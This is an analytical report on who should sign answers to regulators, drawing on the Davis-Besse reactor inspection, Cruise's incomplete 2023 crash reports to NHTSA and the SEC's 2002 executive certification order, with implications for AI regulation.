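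The jury's and the board's decisions are compatible because they did not have to find the same thing. The jury could convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, whereas the staff had accused him of knowing it. The staff argued that his conviction should settle the matter, but the jurors had not said whether they found that he knew the truth or that he avoided it. The board also heard its own witnesses and could believe different people than the jury had.

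The commissioners upheld the board's decision on 27 August 2010. They accepted that the jury might have relied on deliberate ignorance, so its verdict did not establish the actual knowledge that the NRC's staff had alleged. A week later they ordered their lawyers to review how criminal and regulatory cases affect each other, including "the degree of knowledge required" to punish an individual for deliberate misconduct (Vietti-Cook (2010), in *Staff Requirements*).

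The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) denied Geisen's request for more than $250,000 in legal fees from the government, partly because the staff's position in the case against him had been "substantially justified". It was also unclear whether the fees were his to recover, because FENOC had agreed to indemnify him.

His victory made little practical difference. The ban would have expired in January 2011 anyway, and his probation was due to keep him out of the industry until that May. A law that makes someone personally liable for an answer therefore has to define knowledge, preferably in the same way for the regulator and the criminal courts. Otherwise a person can win one case and still serve much the same penalty because of the other.

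### Siemaszko as culprit and whistleblower

Siemaszko's case is harder to reconcile with the view that safety specialists should answer regulators, because he knew more about the 2000 inspection than anybody else and he supplied the false numbers. He told the NRC in meetings that he was "at peace in his soul" about the results. In April 2005 the NRC banned him from the industry for five years. A jury convicted him in August 2008, and he too received probation and a fine instead of prison.

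But Siemaszko had also tried to get the lid cleaned. During the 2000 shutdown, he reported that the nozzles could not be properly inspected unless the lid was free of boric acid, and he placed a formal hold on it that had to be cleared before the reactor could restart. Geisen lifted the hold, stating that workers would remove all the deposits first, but they did not. FENOC fired Siemaszko after the cavity was found, and he complained that the company had punished him for raising safety concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, took his side, and his supporters called him a scapegoat.

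The Labor Department investigated Siemaszko's complaint and dismissed it. According to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008), an investigator testified that Siemaszko had admitted lying to the NRC and that the company had fired him for that reason. This is the prosecutors' summary of their own witness's testimony, but the jury's verdict is consistent with it.

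The two descriptions of Siemaszko can both be true. An engineer can raise a real concern, lose the argument, and a year later help his employer conceal the problem. By then, telling the truth would have meant an expensive shutdown and shown that he had left deposits on the lid. If the law had required him to sign, he would have had the same reasons to write 90 per cent. Protections for specialists who report bad news don't help much when the news is partly about their own work.

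### The executives nobody charged

In April 2002 the NRC's Office of Investigations began an inquiry into whether FENOC and its individual employees had failed to give complete and accurate information, and it reported sixteen months later. The Justice Department then ran a criminal investigation. Neither investigation excluded executives from its scope, but prosecutors indicted nobody senior to Geisen. The department's announcements of the charges, the convictions and Geisen's sentence do not mention Campbell or show how closely anyone examined what he knew.

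To convict Campbell, prosecutors would have needed evidence that he knew the answer was false or had deliberately avoided finding out. The president of Acme Markets was convicted under a doctrine that punishes executives for failing to use their power to prevent an offence, but the law on false statements to agencies has no such doctrine. Campbell's distance from the inspection therefore protected him, and asking more about the videos would have increased his risk in signing.

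For anyone designing a signature rule, the strongest lesson of the case is that the oath did nothing to bring Campbell the information the NRC wanted, which FENOC had on tape and in reports going back to 1996. Requiring him to state what he had checked would have exposed that gap, because he would have had to either write that he had relied on a concurrence sheet or send someone to count the nozzles on the tape. Even a count might have failed if he had sent Siemaszko to do it. The safest course for the NRC was to ask for the tapes and count the nozzles itself.

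But Davis-Besse was one of 69 plants that received the bulletin. Senior officers commonly signed such replies in 2001, and presumably few had inspected a reactor lid themselves. Most of their answers may have been accurate, in which case the arrangement usually worked, or some may have been wrong without anyone finding a hole in the lid. We also can't tell from this case whether a chief executive's signature would have made a difference, since nobody asked for one.

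### The demand of May 2007

Five years after the discovery of the cavity, the NRC had to compel the same company to explain itself again. FENOC was claiming insurance money for the damage, and consultants at Exponent, an engineering firm, had written a report to support the claim. They concluded that the corrosion had progressed much faster than FENOC had told the NRC in 2002. Either they were right and other plants might have far less warning of a dangerous leak than the NRC assumed, or they were wrong and FENOC was giving its insurer a different account from the one it had given the NRC.

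FENOC had not promptly told the NRC about the report, and its first explanation did not satisfy the agency. On 14 May 2007 the NRC issued a formal demand for information, which is more accusatory than a request under section 50.54(f). The agency asked FENOC to explain its position on the report and why the NRC should trust it to recognize and pass on important safety information. The company replied in writing in June, and two weeks later its senior executives defended the reply at a public meeting with the NRC.

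This time senior executives were better placed to answer the demand. Engineers could judge whether the consultants were right about the speed of corrosion, but the NRC also wanted to know why nobody had connected an insurance claim with the company's duties to its regulator. That was a failure between departments, and an engineer responsible for the reactor lid could not fully explain it or fix it. In August 2007 the NRC issued an order confirming changes that FENOC had agreed to make. The company had to train its staff to recognize what the NRC needed to know, and to check reports written for commercial purposes for information that affected safety.

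## Cruise: an incomplete crash report by a self-driving car developer

On 3 October 2023 a paralegal at Cruise, a self-driving car company mostly owned by General Motors, sent the American road safety regulator a report on a crash the night before. The report did not mention that a driverless Cruise car had dragged a woman along the street. The paralegal later said he had not known about it, but more than 100 of his colleagues had. He filed the report with very little review, unlike the answer at Davis-Besse, which went through a long chain of internal signatures before an executive certified it.

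### The Standing General Order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive a car without human supervision, and some driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. This Standing General Order is legally an information demand, because NHTSA issued it under its power to make anyone file reports or answer specific questions. But the companies must report each new crash without being asked again, so in practice the order works like a standing duty.

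NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force at the time of the Cruise crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its later settlement with Cruise, lists the deadlines. A company had to report certain crashes within a day of learning about them and update the report on the tenth day. If it learned anything material after that, it had to file again by the fifteenth of the following month. Each report had to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

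NHTSA addresses the order to companies and apparently lets them choose who files. The agency can legally demand answers under oath, and its orders to individual manufacturers have often required a responsible officer to swear that the company made a proper inquiry. But a paralegal filed Cruise's first two reports on this crash, and in the consent order NHTSA objected only to what the reports left out.

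NHTSA issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in April 2025, and it took effect that June. A 2026 Department of Transportation filing to extend the reporting requirement still cited it. The order is also addressed to manufacturers and operators, but it gives them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time would not have helped Cruise much, because one of its engineers worked out what had happened in about six hours.

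### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023 a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 19 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car was programmed to pull over after one. It set off again with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

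Exponent, the engineering firm that had written FENOC's insurance report in the Davis-Besse case, investigated the technical cause of the crash for Cruise. It concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an alert driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The Nissan's driver fled, and the first news stories blamed Cruise's car alone. Cruise had a short video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent much of the night trying to get the stories corrected.

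### Who knew about the dragging

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for the boards of Cruise and GM, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, so their description of the meetings comes from Cruise's side, but they could check people's memories against messages written on the day.

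A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and photographed it. His pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., but Quinn Emanuel could not tell whether anyone opened them. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an emergency chat channel with 77 colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. He based this on the car's technical data.

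More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. crisis meeting and discussed Wood's finding. During the meeting the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. At 6:45 a.m. the senior leadership team discussed the dragging and decided not to correct Cruise's public statement, which did not mention it. That afternoon communications staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

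### What Cruise told officials

Cruise had a 45-second video of the whole crash, including the dragging. It planned to play the video in the day's meetings with officials and wait for questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself.

Cruise briefed NHTSA before the other regulators. In a preparatory meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes, and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. On the call with NHTSA, Wood played the video from home over a poor internet connection, and it kept freezing. At least two people remembered that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Afterwards Andrew Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer on the call, told a colleague that the video had cut out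 before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the full recording, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m.

The next meeting was with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV insists that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered showing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer did not settle the question. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, was in the room with the DMV's director. He said that he watched the officials' reactions more than the screen and that he left still unaware of the dragging.

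The video finally played properly at 3:30 p.m., when Wood showed it to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video before.

A Cruise manager also called an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, and read from approved talking points that left out the dragging. He says he offered to show her the video and she declined. She said in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. Internal messages written before the dispute partly support his account.

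On 5 October the CPUC formally demanded information from Cruise within 14 days. Cruise answered on the last day, enclosing the full video and writing that the car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of its lane. In the industry, that phrase means trying to come to a safe stop. It gave no indication that a woman was under the car.

### The reports to NHTSA

The paralegal had primary responsibility for Cruise's NHTSA reports, including deciding whether a crash needed one. Cruise's rules required Fenrick and the communications director, Erik Moser, to approve a one-day report. The paralegal sent a draft to both of them and to his supervisor, Rubenstein, at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October, just as Fenrick's meeting with the DMV was due to start. Colleagues made small changes, such as replacing "launched" with "deflected" to describe how the Nissan sent the woman in front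 of Cruise's car. Nobody discussed adding that Cruise's car had dragged her, and the paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

The paralegal needed no approval for the ten-day report unless he decided that something had changed. He asked three colleagues in a chat message whether there were any updates, "In particular, any status on the ped?" One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of the woman's medical condition. The paralegal thought this answered both questions, checked the incident database and filed the same narrative again, stating that there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October and NHTSA to the 11th. *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim about the dragging on 6 October, but Cruise's report still did not mention it.

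GM, Cruise's parent company, prompted the correction. After speaking to GM, Bleich asked for a copy of the first report and whether any later one mentioned the second movement. Rubenstein thought a new report didn't need to mention it, because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall notice. After more urging from GM, Bleich insisted, and on 3 November Cruise filed a report stating that the car had pulled the woman forward.

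The table shows what each person knew when Cruise filed the first report, and what part they had in the two incomplete ones.

| Person | Knowledge of the dragging when Cruise filed on 3 October | Part in the two incomplete reports |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | None, by his own account | Drafted and filed both |
| Andrew Rubenstein, managing counsel | Yes, from the morning at the latest | Received and commented on the first draft |
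| Alicia Fenrick, deputy general counsel | Yes, from the morning at the latest | Required approver of the first |
| Erik Moser, communications director | Not established | Required approver of the first |
| Matt Wood, director of systems integrity | Yes, from 3:45 a.m. | None described |
| Jeff Bleich, chief legal officer | Yes, from about noon, by his own account | Reviewed neither |
| Gil West, chief operating officer | Yes, from about 6:25 a.m. | None described |
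| Kyle Vogt, chief executive | Yes, from the early morning | None described |

Vogt had told employees that nothing would go to the media without his approval, but he apparently made no such rule for reports to the federal regulator.

### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect. Its reasons were that the cars behaved unsafely around pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement at the meeting on 3 October. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and on 2 November it told NHTSA that it was recalling the driving systems in 950 cars.

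RetailWire's *GM’s Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024) noted that Vogt left in November. Cruise fired nine executives, including the chief operating officer and the chief legal officer, according to Claims Journal (2024). Bleich therefore lost his job even though he had ordered the correction. In December Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and misleading the public about it. In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The judge ordered the company to bring a witness with personal knowledge of the Quinn Emanuel report to a hearing, so it could not just send a lawyer to argue. That June they settled for $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), or $7,500 for each of the 15 days.

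NHTSA signed its consent order with Cruise on 26 September 2024 and announced it four days later (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also had to meet with NHTSA and report on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements every 90 days for two years, which NHTSA could extend to three. Within 60 days, it had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports. Cruise had already reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

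The order does not require any officer to sign or certify Cruise's reports. It also releases the company's current and former officers and employees from civil penalties over past crash reports. The closest thing to a new senior duty is Cruise's commitment to have GM's representatives attend the regular meetings. That was sensible, because GM had got the third report corrected.

The criminal case ended on 14 November 2024. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it to prosecutors each year. Prosecutors charged only the company, and the announcement mentions no certification by an executive. One reason prosecutors gave for the agreement was that Cruise no longer employed the people it had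 identified as responsible.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company majority-owned by GM. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the company from carrying passengers in driverless cars in its home city. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

### Why Cruise left out the dragging

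Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a crime that includes an intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. These positions are hard to reconcile fully. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies under investigation, while prosecutors had seen some of Cruise's privileged documents and interviewed its witnesses. But a company may admit a charge mainly to avoid a trial, and the admission does not show which employee had the intent. An intent to influence an investigation is also arguably broader than an intent to deceive, since someone can steer investigators towards the Nissan without wanting to hide the rest of what happened.

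The best evidence against a cover-up is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video an hour before it filed the first report. It also showed the video to city officials, who would probably talk to the state. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

Even so, two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials did not notice, and one of them remembered the words "we dodged a bullet". After the call with NHTSA, Cruise's staff marked the prepared question about the second movement as "[Not discussed]", but nobody contacted the agency to discuss it. When the DMV asked in writing for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise first showed it a version from six, without the low front cameras that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. It uploaded the full video later that day, after officials objected.

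Poor coordination explains much of Cruise's incomplete reporting. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) emphasized that some employees learned of the dragging while they were showing the video to officials. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m. The ten-day report appears to have been incomplete by accident, because of an ambiguous chat message and a rule that let one badly informed person decide that nothing had changed.

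The first report is harder to explain that way, because Fenrick and Rubenstein both knew about the dragging and received the draft. Some Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative had to cover only the collision. That reading is very weak, because the form refers to "post-crash details", but Rubenstein still held a version of it in November, when he had little to gain from silence. The employee who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting system thought the dragging belonged in the report, but was on holiday when the crash happened.

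Rubenstein also drafted an answer for a staff meeting in late October, when an employee asked why the report had omitted the second movement. He wrote that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video that morning, although he had told a colleague the same day that the video cut out. Fenrick approved the draft, but Bleich did not use it. Rubenstein may have been careless, since many people at Cruise had by then convinced themselves that every regulator had seen everything.

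Deference to lawyers and public relations staff is therefore part of the explanation. The report's two required approvers were a lawyer and a communications director, and no engineer had to see it. The company was also preoccupied with proving that another driver had caused the crash. The reviewers most likely saw the first report as a notice of a collision and were content to let NHTSA find the dragging in the video. If so, the omission was more than an oversight by the paralegal, though it fell short of a plot to hide evidence.

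### Whether a different signatory would have helped

Wood would probably have written a better first report than the paralegal did. He knew about the dragging before anyone else on the company's headquarters team, and he would have found it hard to describe the "post-crash details" without mentioning it. But he attended all four of the day's meetings with officials and did not raise it himself in any of them. He seems to have followed the agreed plan. A specialist who signs a report that lawyers and executives have already shaped could do the same, so Wood's signature would have helped most if he had also written the narrative.

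Fenrick's position was much like that of an accountable officer. She knew the central fact and had the power to stop the report, yet it was sent without mentioning the dragging. An oath might have made her read the form more carefully, but it would have had less effect if she sincerely believed that the form did not require mention of the dragging.

Requiring Vogt's signature might have forced someone to brief him properly. After the DMV suspended the permits, he complained that he had received "inconsistent reports as to what was shared". But his handling of the media statement, which he controlled, suggests that his approval would have been a weak safeguard. After the dragging came to light, he took part in the discussion about whether to correct the statement, and the company left it unchanged. He might have treated a regulator with more respect than a reporter, especially under threat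 of prosecution, but nothing he did on 3 October shows it.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer both approve every crash report. This is a good pairing because the engineer knows what the car did and the lawyer should know what the form requires. The recommendation would also have removed the communications director's veto. The firm argued less convincingly that responsibility for disclosure should rest mainly with lawyers and government affairs staff instead of engineers such as Wood. Cruise's lawyers had that responsibility for the first report, and they misread the form.

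NHTSA could have made the omission less likely without changing who signed the report. For example, it could have asked separately whether the vehicle moved again after first stopping, and the paralegal would have gone to an engineer for the answer. NHTSA discovered the dragging by watching the video, so it could also require companies to attach the full video to the first report and have someone who has watched it confirm that the narrative matches.

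## The 2002 order that made chief executives swear to their accounts

The Davis-Besse and Cruise cases each involved one company, so neither can show what a different signatory would usually achieve. But in the summer of 2002 an American regulator ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of almost a thousand companies to swear to their accounts, most of them by the same deadline. Economists could follow share prices as the executives signed, and compare some of the companies with others that had received no order.

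### An order addressed to executives

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued the order on 27 June 2002. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt the previous December after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom had admitted misstating $3.8 billion of costs two days before the order. In the SEC's announcement (2002), its chairman, Harvey Pitt, said he wanted executives to swear that their numbers were correct and that "they've left nothing important out".

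The order was legally a demand for information, made under the SEC's power to investigate. It opened an inquiry into the accounts of listed companies with revenue above $1.2 billion in their last financial year. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) put the number of companies at 947 and explained that the chief executive and the finance chief each had to file a separate statement, while the companies themselves had to file nothing under the order. The statements were due on the same day as the company's next regular report, starting on 14 August. Each officer therefore received the demand, signed the answer and was liable if it was false. The accountants who had compiled the figures did not have to sign anything.

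The SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002) limited the oath to "the best of my knowledge, based upon a review of the covered reports". The officer swore that the company's latest annual report, and the main reports it had filed since, contained no untrue statement of a material fact and omitted nothing whose absence would make them misleading. The officer also had to state whether he or she had reviewed the statement with the board's audit committee, and sign in front of a notary.

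An executive who could not swear to this had to explain why, also under oath. If an officer changed any of the wording or attached a cover letter that qualified it, the SEC treated that as declining to certify and expected an explanation. It published every statement on its website and listed those that matched the form separately from "all others", so lawyers could not hide a reservation in the wording. The option to explain also helped honest executives, because a law that only requires people to certify forces someone with real doubts to either swear falsely or disobey it.

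The duty applied to whoever held the job, so a chief executive who had started a week earlier had to swear to reports that her predecessor had approved, or explain why she couldn't. The SEC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours on average, which is enough time to read a year of reports and question the people who wrote them, but far too little to recheck a large company's books.

### The companies that did not certify

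Reports from 691 of the companies were due on 14 August. Six days later the SEC announced that the officers of 16 of them had filed an explanation or some other wording instead of the required oath. Only one company, which was in bankruptcy liquidation, had neither filed nor obtained an extension.

Griffin (2003), an accounting professor, sent the SEC a study he had written with David Lont, which found that 64 companies missed the deadline and only 334 statements met the requirements by the end of the following day. These figures look much worse, but many of the 64 companies had extensions, and the 334 probably reflects a backlog of paper forms, since the SEC's staff had accepted the great majority of statements by 20 August.

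WorldCom and Qwest, another telephone company, both filed statements saying that an SEC investigation prevented their officers from swearing to their accounts, according to Computerworld's *Network vendor chiefs sign SEC statements*. Investors already knew that these two and the other companies that failed to certify were in trouble, so they learned little from the list of refusals. A similar list could be more useful to an AI regulator, because outsiders know much less about a private company's safety tests than investors knew about WorldCom.

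Pitt said that the order "had the desired effect". The high rate of compliance is weaker evidence of this than he suggested, because it shows only that executives were willing to sign. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, swore to his company's accounts on 14 August. The SEC later accused the company of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999.

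### Sarbanes-Oxley and the spread of sub-certification

Congress made executive certification a permanent requirement while the order was still in effect. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of accounting and auditing, on 30 July 2002. Two of its sections require the chief executive and the finance chief to certify their company's reports. One of them, section 906, applied immediately to every American or foreign company that files reports with the SEC, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2002) told its clients. Many executives therefore filed two kinds of certification on 14 August, one for their old reports and another for the new one, as a lawyer explained that day in PBS's *Vouching for Veracity*.

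| | Order of June 2002 | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Once | Every annual and quarterly report | Every periodic report with financial statements |
| Oath before a notary | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge qualifier | "To the best of my knowledge" | "Based on the officer's knowledge" | None in the words of the statute |
| Criminal penalty for a false certification | None of its own, though general laws applied | None of its own, though general laws applied | Up to $1 million and 10 years if knowing; up to $5 million and 20 years if wilful |

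As with perjury, the lack of a knowledge qualifier in section 906 matters little in a criminal court, because an officer commits the crime only if she knows the report breaks the rules or misrepresents the company's finances.

Under the June order, an officer who had read the reports and noticed nothing wrong could swear with a clear conscience. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the rule that put section 302 into effect on 29 August, kept the qualifier, whose wording Compliance Week had published in a summary of the proposal. More importantly, it added a requirement that the signing officers vouch for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", the arrangements for getting important facts to them in time. Under the original rule, they had to evaluate these within the 90 days before each report, according to Mondaq's *Section 302 of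 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls.

Under such a rule, an officer in Guy Campbell's position at Davis-Besse, who certified an answer without knowing what the inspection videos showed, could still say that nobody had told him about them. But he would also have to explain why he had certified a system that didn't bring them to his attention.

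Sub-certification spread through large companies because a chief executive cannot personally check thousands of transactions, although neither section requires it. Typically, the accountant at each subsidiary signs a quarterly statement that the subsidiary's figures are complete and that she knows of no fraud or unrecorded deal. The division's manager collects these statements and signs for the division, the chief accountant signs for the whole company, and the finance chief and chief executive sign last. Many companies also have a committee of lawyers and accountants that reviews the exceptions people have noted.

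This works best when it puts a direct question to someone who knows the answer. A sales manager who has secretly promised a customer that it can return the goods might never mention the promise, but she will find it harder to lie on a signed form that asks about such promises. It can also become like the Green Sheet at Davis-Besse, where managers mostly checked for other people's signatures. Executives may like it partly because it gives them written evidence that they acted in good faith.

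### How investors reacted

Most research on the June order uses *event studies*. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual movement on the day of an event to get the *abnormal return*. If a company's shares rise by 1.5 per cent on a day when they would normally have risen by 0.5 per cent, the abnormal return is 1 per cent. The researcher averages over many companies to try to cancel out unrelated news about each one.

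In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant price reaction when executives certified, or around 15 August for companies whose executives had failed to certify. Trading volume and volatility did not change significantly either. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in a university news item (Yeager, 2007, *FSU researcher*). He concluded that certification imposed costs without much benefit.

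Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found a reaction among banks. The order covered 44 bank holding companies, the parent companies of commercial banks. Hirtle excluded four whose main business was something else, such as insurance, and the other 40 all certified between 31 July and 14 August. On the day a company certified, its shares rose on average only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more than expected, which could easily have been chance.

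The first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained between 2.2 and 2.45 per cent on 31 July, while the banks that had not yet certified gained an average of about 0.45 to 0.75 per cent. Hirtle suggests that investors saw two banks certify and guessed that the others would too, so the later filings gave them little news. She added each bank's abnormal return on 31 July to the one on its own certification day and found an average total of between 0.85 and 1 per cent, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

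She then looked at the 25 next-largest bank holding companies, which were too small for the order to cover. Their shares did not react on the same days, so general news about banking is unlikely to explain the result. Analysts' profit forecasts for the certifying banks also moved closer together over the following year or so, compared with forecasts for the smaller banks.

Most of Hirtle's estimate still depends on one day, and she had no reason to single out that day until after the first banks had certified. Bush had also signed Sarbanes-Oxley the day before. The new law is a less likely explanation for the gains because it applied to the smaller banks too, but investors may have expected it to affect large and small banks differently. Hirtle removed three banks because of unrelated news, which left 37, few enough that some unusual ones could affect the average. The median bank gained about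 as much as the average, which suggests that outliers don't explain the result.

#### Why the two studies could disagree

Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to judge. An investor can estimate what a steel mill is worth more easily than whether a bank's business borrowers will repay their loans. If investors doubted banks' accounts more than other companies', they would learn more from a banker's oath. Hirtle's results fit this explanation, because the gains were larger at banks with more business and commercial property loans, and at banks whose debt the two main rating agencies graded differently. A reaction at 40 banks could also disappear in an average over 688 companies.

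Timing is another possible reason. Bhattacharya and his colleagues looked for a reaction around each company's own certification date. If investors had already drawn conclusions from the first companies to file, that test would miss most of the effect.

Griffin and Lont also thought the design of the earlier study made a reaction hard to find. Many companies that had not certified by the deadline were simply late, so comparing them with the others revealed little. The study measured volatility on the key days against an average that included those days, and it did not allow for profit announcements on some of them. Griffin and Lont compared the size of price movements, up or down, with those around the same companies' filings in earlier years. They found larger movements around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications.

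Prices can move more because the oath makes investors trust a report or because investors are unsure what the new rules will cost. Griffin favoured the second explanation and warned the SEC that companies would have to pay more to raise money if the uncertainty lasted.

The disagreement extends beyond banks. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that companies that had certified by 14 August earned positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between buying and selling prices for their shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, booked revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found that it also mattered who signed, since investors reacted more favourably when the chief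 executive owned more of the company's shares or sat on other companies' boards.

*SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022) reports a positive reaction across 833 companies, but it adds little to the evidence. Its average test value is about 125, whereas almost every value should lie between minus 3 and 3 if certification had no effect. A scaling error is much more likely than a huge response that everyone else missed.

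The signatures probably raised share prices slightly where investors had particular reasons for doubt, and had little effect elsewhere. But share prices measure what investors believed, and HealthSouth's investors had no way of knowing that the accounts Scrushy had sworn to were false.

### Whether the reports became more accurate

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, some companies voluntarily published their executives' signed statements about the accounts. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their profits. A voluntary signature can therefore be a sign of honesty, but the finding doesn't show that signing makes executives honest, because those with clean accounts had less to lose by volunteering. A compulsory signature removes that signal because everybody has to give it.

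In a 2008 study of American companies from 1987 to 2005, Cohen, Dey and Lys found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But they manipulated their profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can harm a company without making its accounts false, so an executive can still certify the results truthfully.

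The study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required audits of companies' internal controls, and Enron's collapse had already frightened boards. Still, the shift in behaviour suggests a risk for AI regulation. If executives must swear to the results of safety tests, a company could run fewer tests or choose easier ones and report the results accurately.

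### Scrushy's trial and the rarity of prosecutions

Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud and testified against him. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him and were now lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

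Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, of fraud. He too said that his finance chief had not told him about it. Ebbers was sentenced to 25 years in prison, even though he had resigned in April 2002 and so never signed a certification under the order or the Act. The two juries heard different witnesses about different men, but the comparison suggests that a certification does little to prove what an executive knew, and that jurors must still decide whether to believe the witnesses who say they told him.

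Scrushy lost in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2009 an Alabama judge found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion. After Davis-Besse, by contrast, a jury convicted David Geisen but a licensing board found in his favour.

Prosecutors have seldom charged anyone under section 906 since. If they can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually prove securities fraud as well, which carries up to 25 years, so the certification charge adds little. If they can't prove knowledge, both charges fail. The threat of prison may still make executives more careful. In *CEO and CFO Certification of Securities Filings Under SEC Order 4-460* (2002), the lawyer Feldman warned worried clients of greater exposure to both prosecution and private lawsuits.

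The SEC has used civil penalties more often, and it also has a remedy that does not depend on what an executive knew. Under section 304 of the Act, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay their bonuses and any profits from selling company shares in the year after the false report. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. An AI law could similarly make an executive lose money if her company gave a materially false answer, without requiring proof of what she knew.

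### The experiment on where people sign

In a famous 2012 paper, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. They ran two laboratory experiments and a field test with customers of a car insurer, who reported driving about 10 per cent more miles when they signed at the top. Shu and her colleagues suggested that signing first made people think about honesty before they had a chance to lie. This seemed to be an easy way of making signatures more effective, and several government agencies tried it.

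In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported finding no benefit from signing first in five new experiments with 4,559 people, or in a close repetition, with 1,235 people, of one of the original laboratory studies. In 2021 outside researchers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

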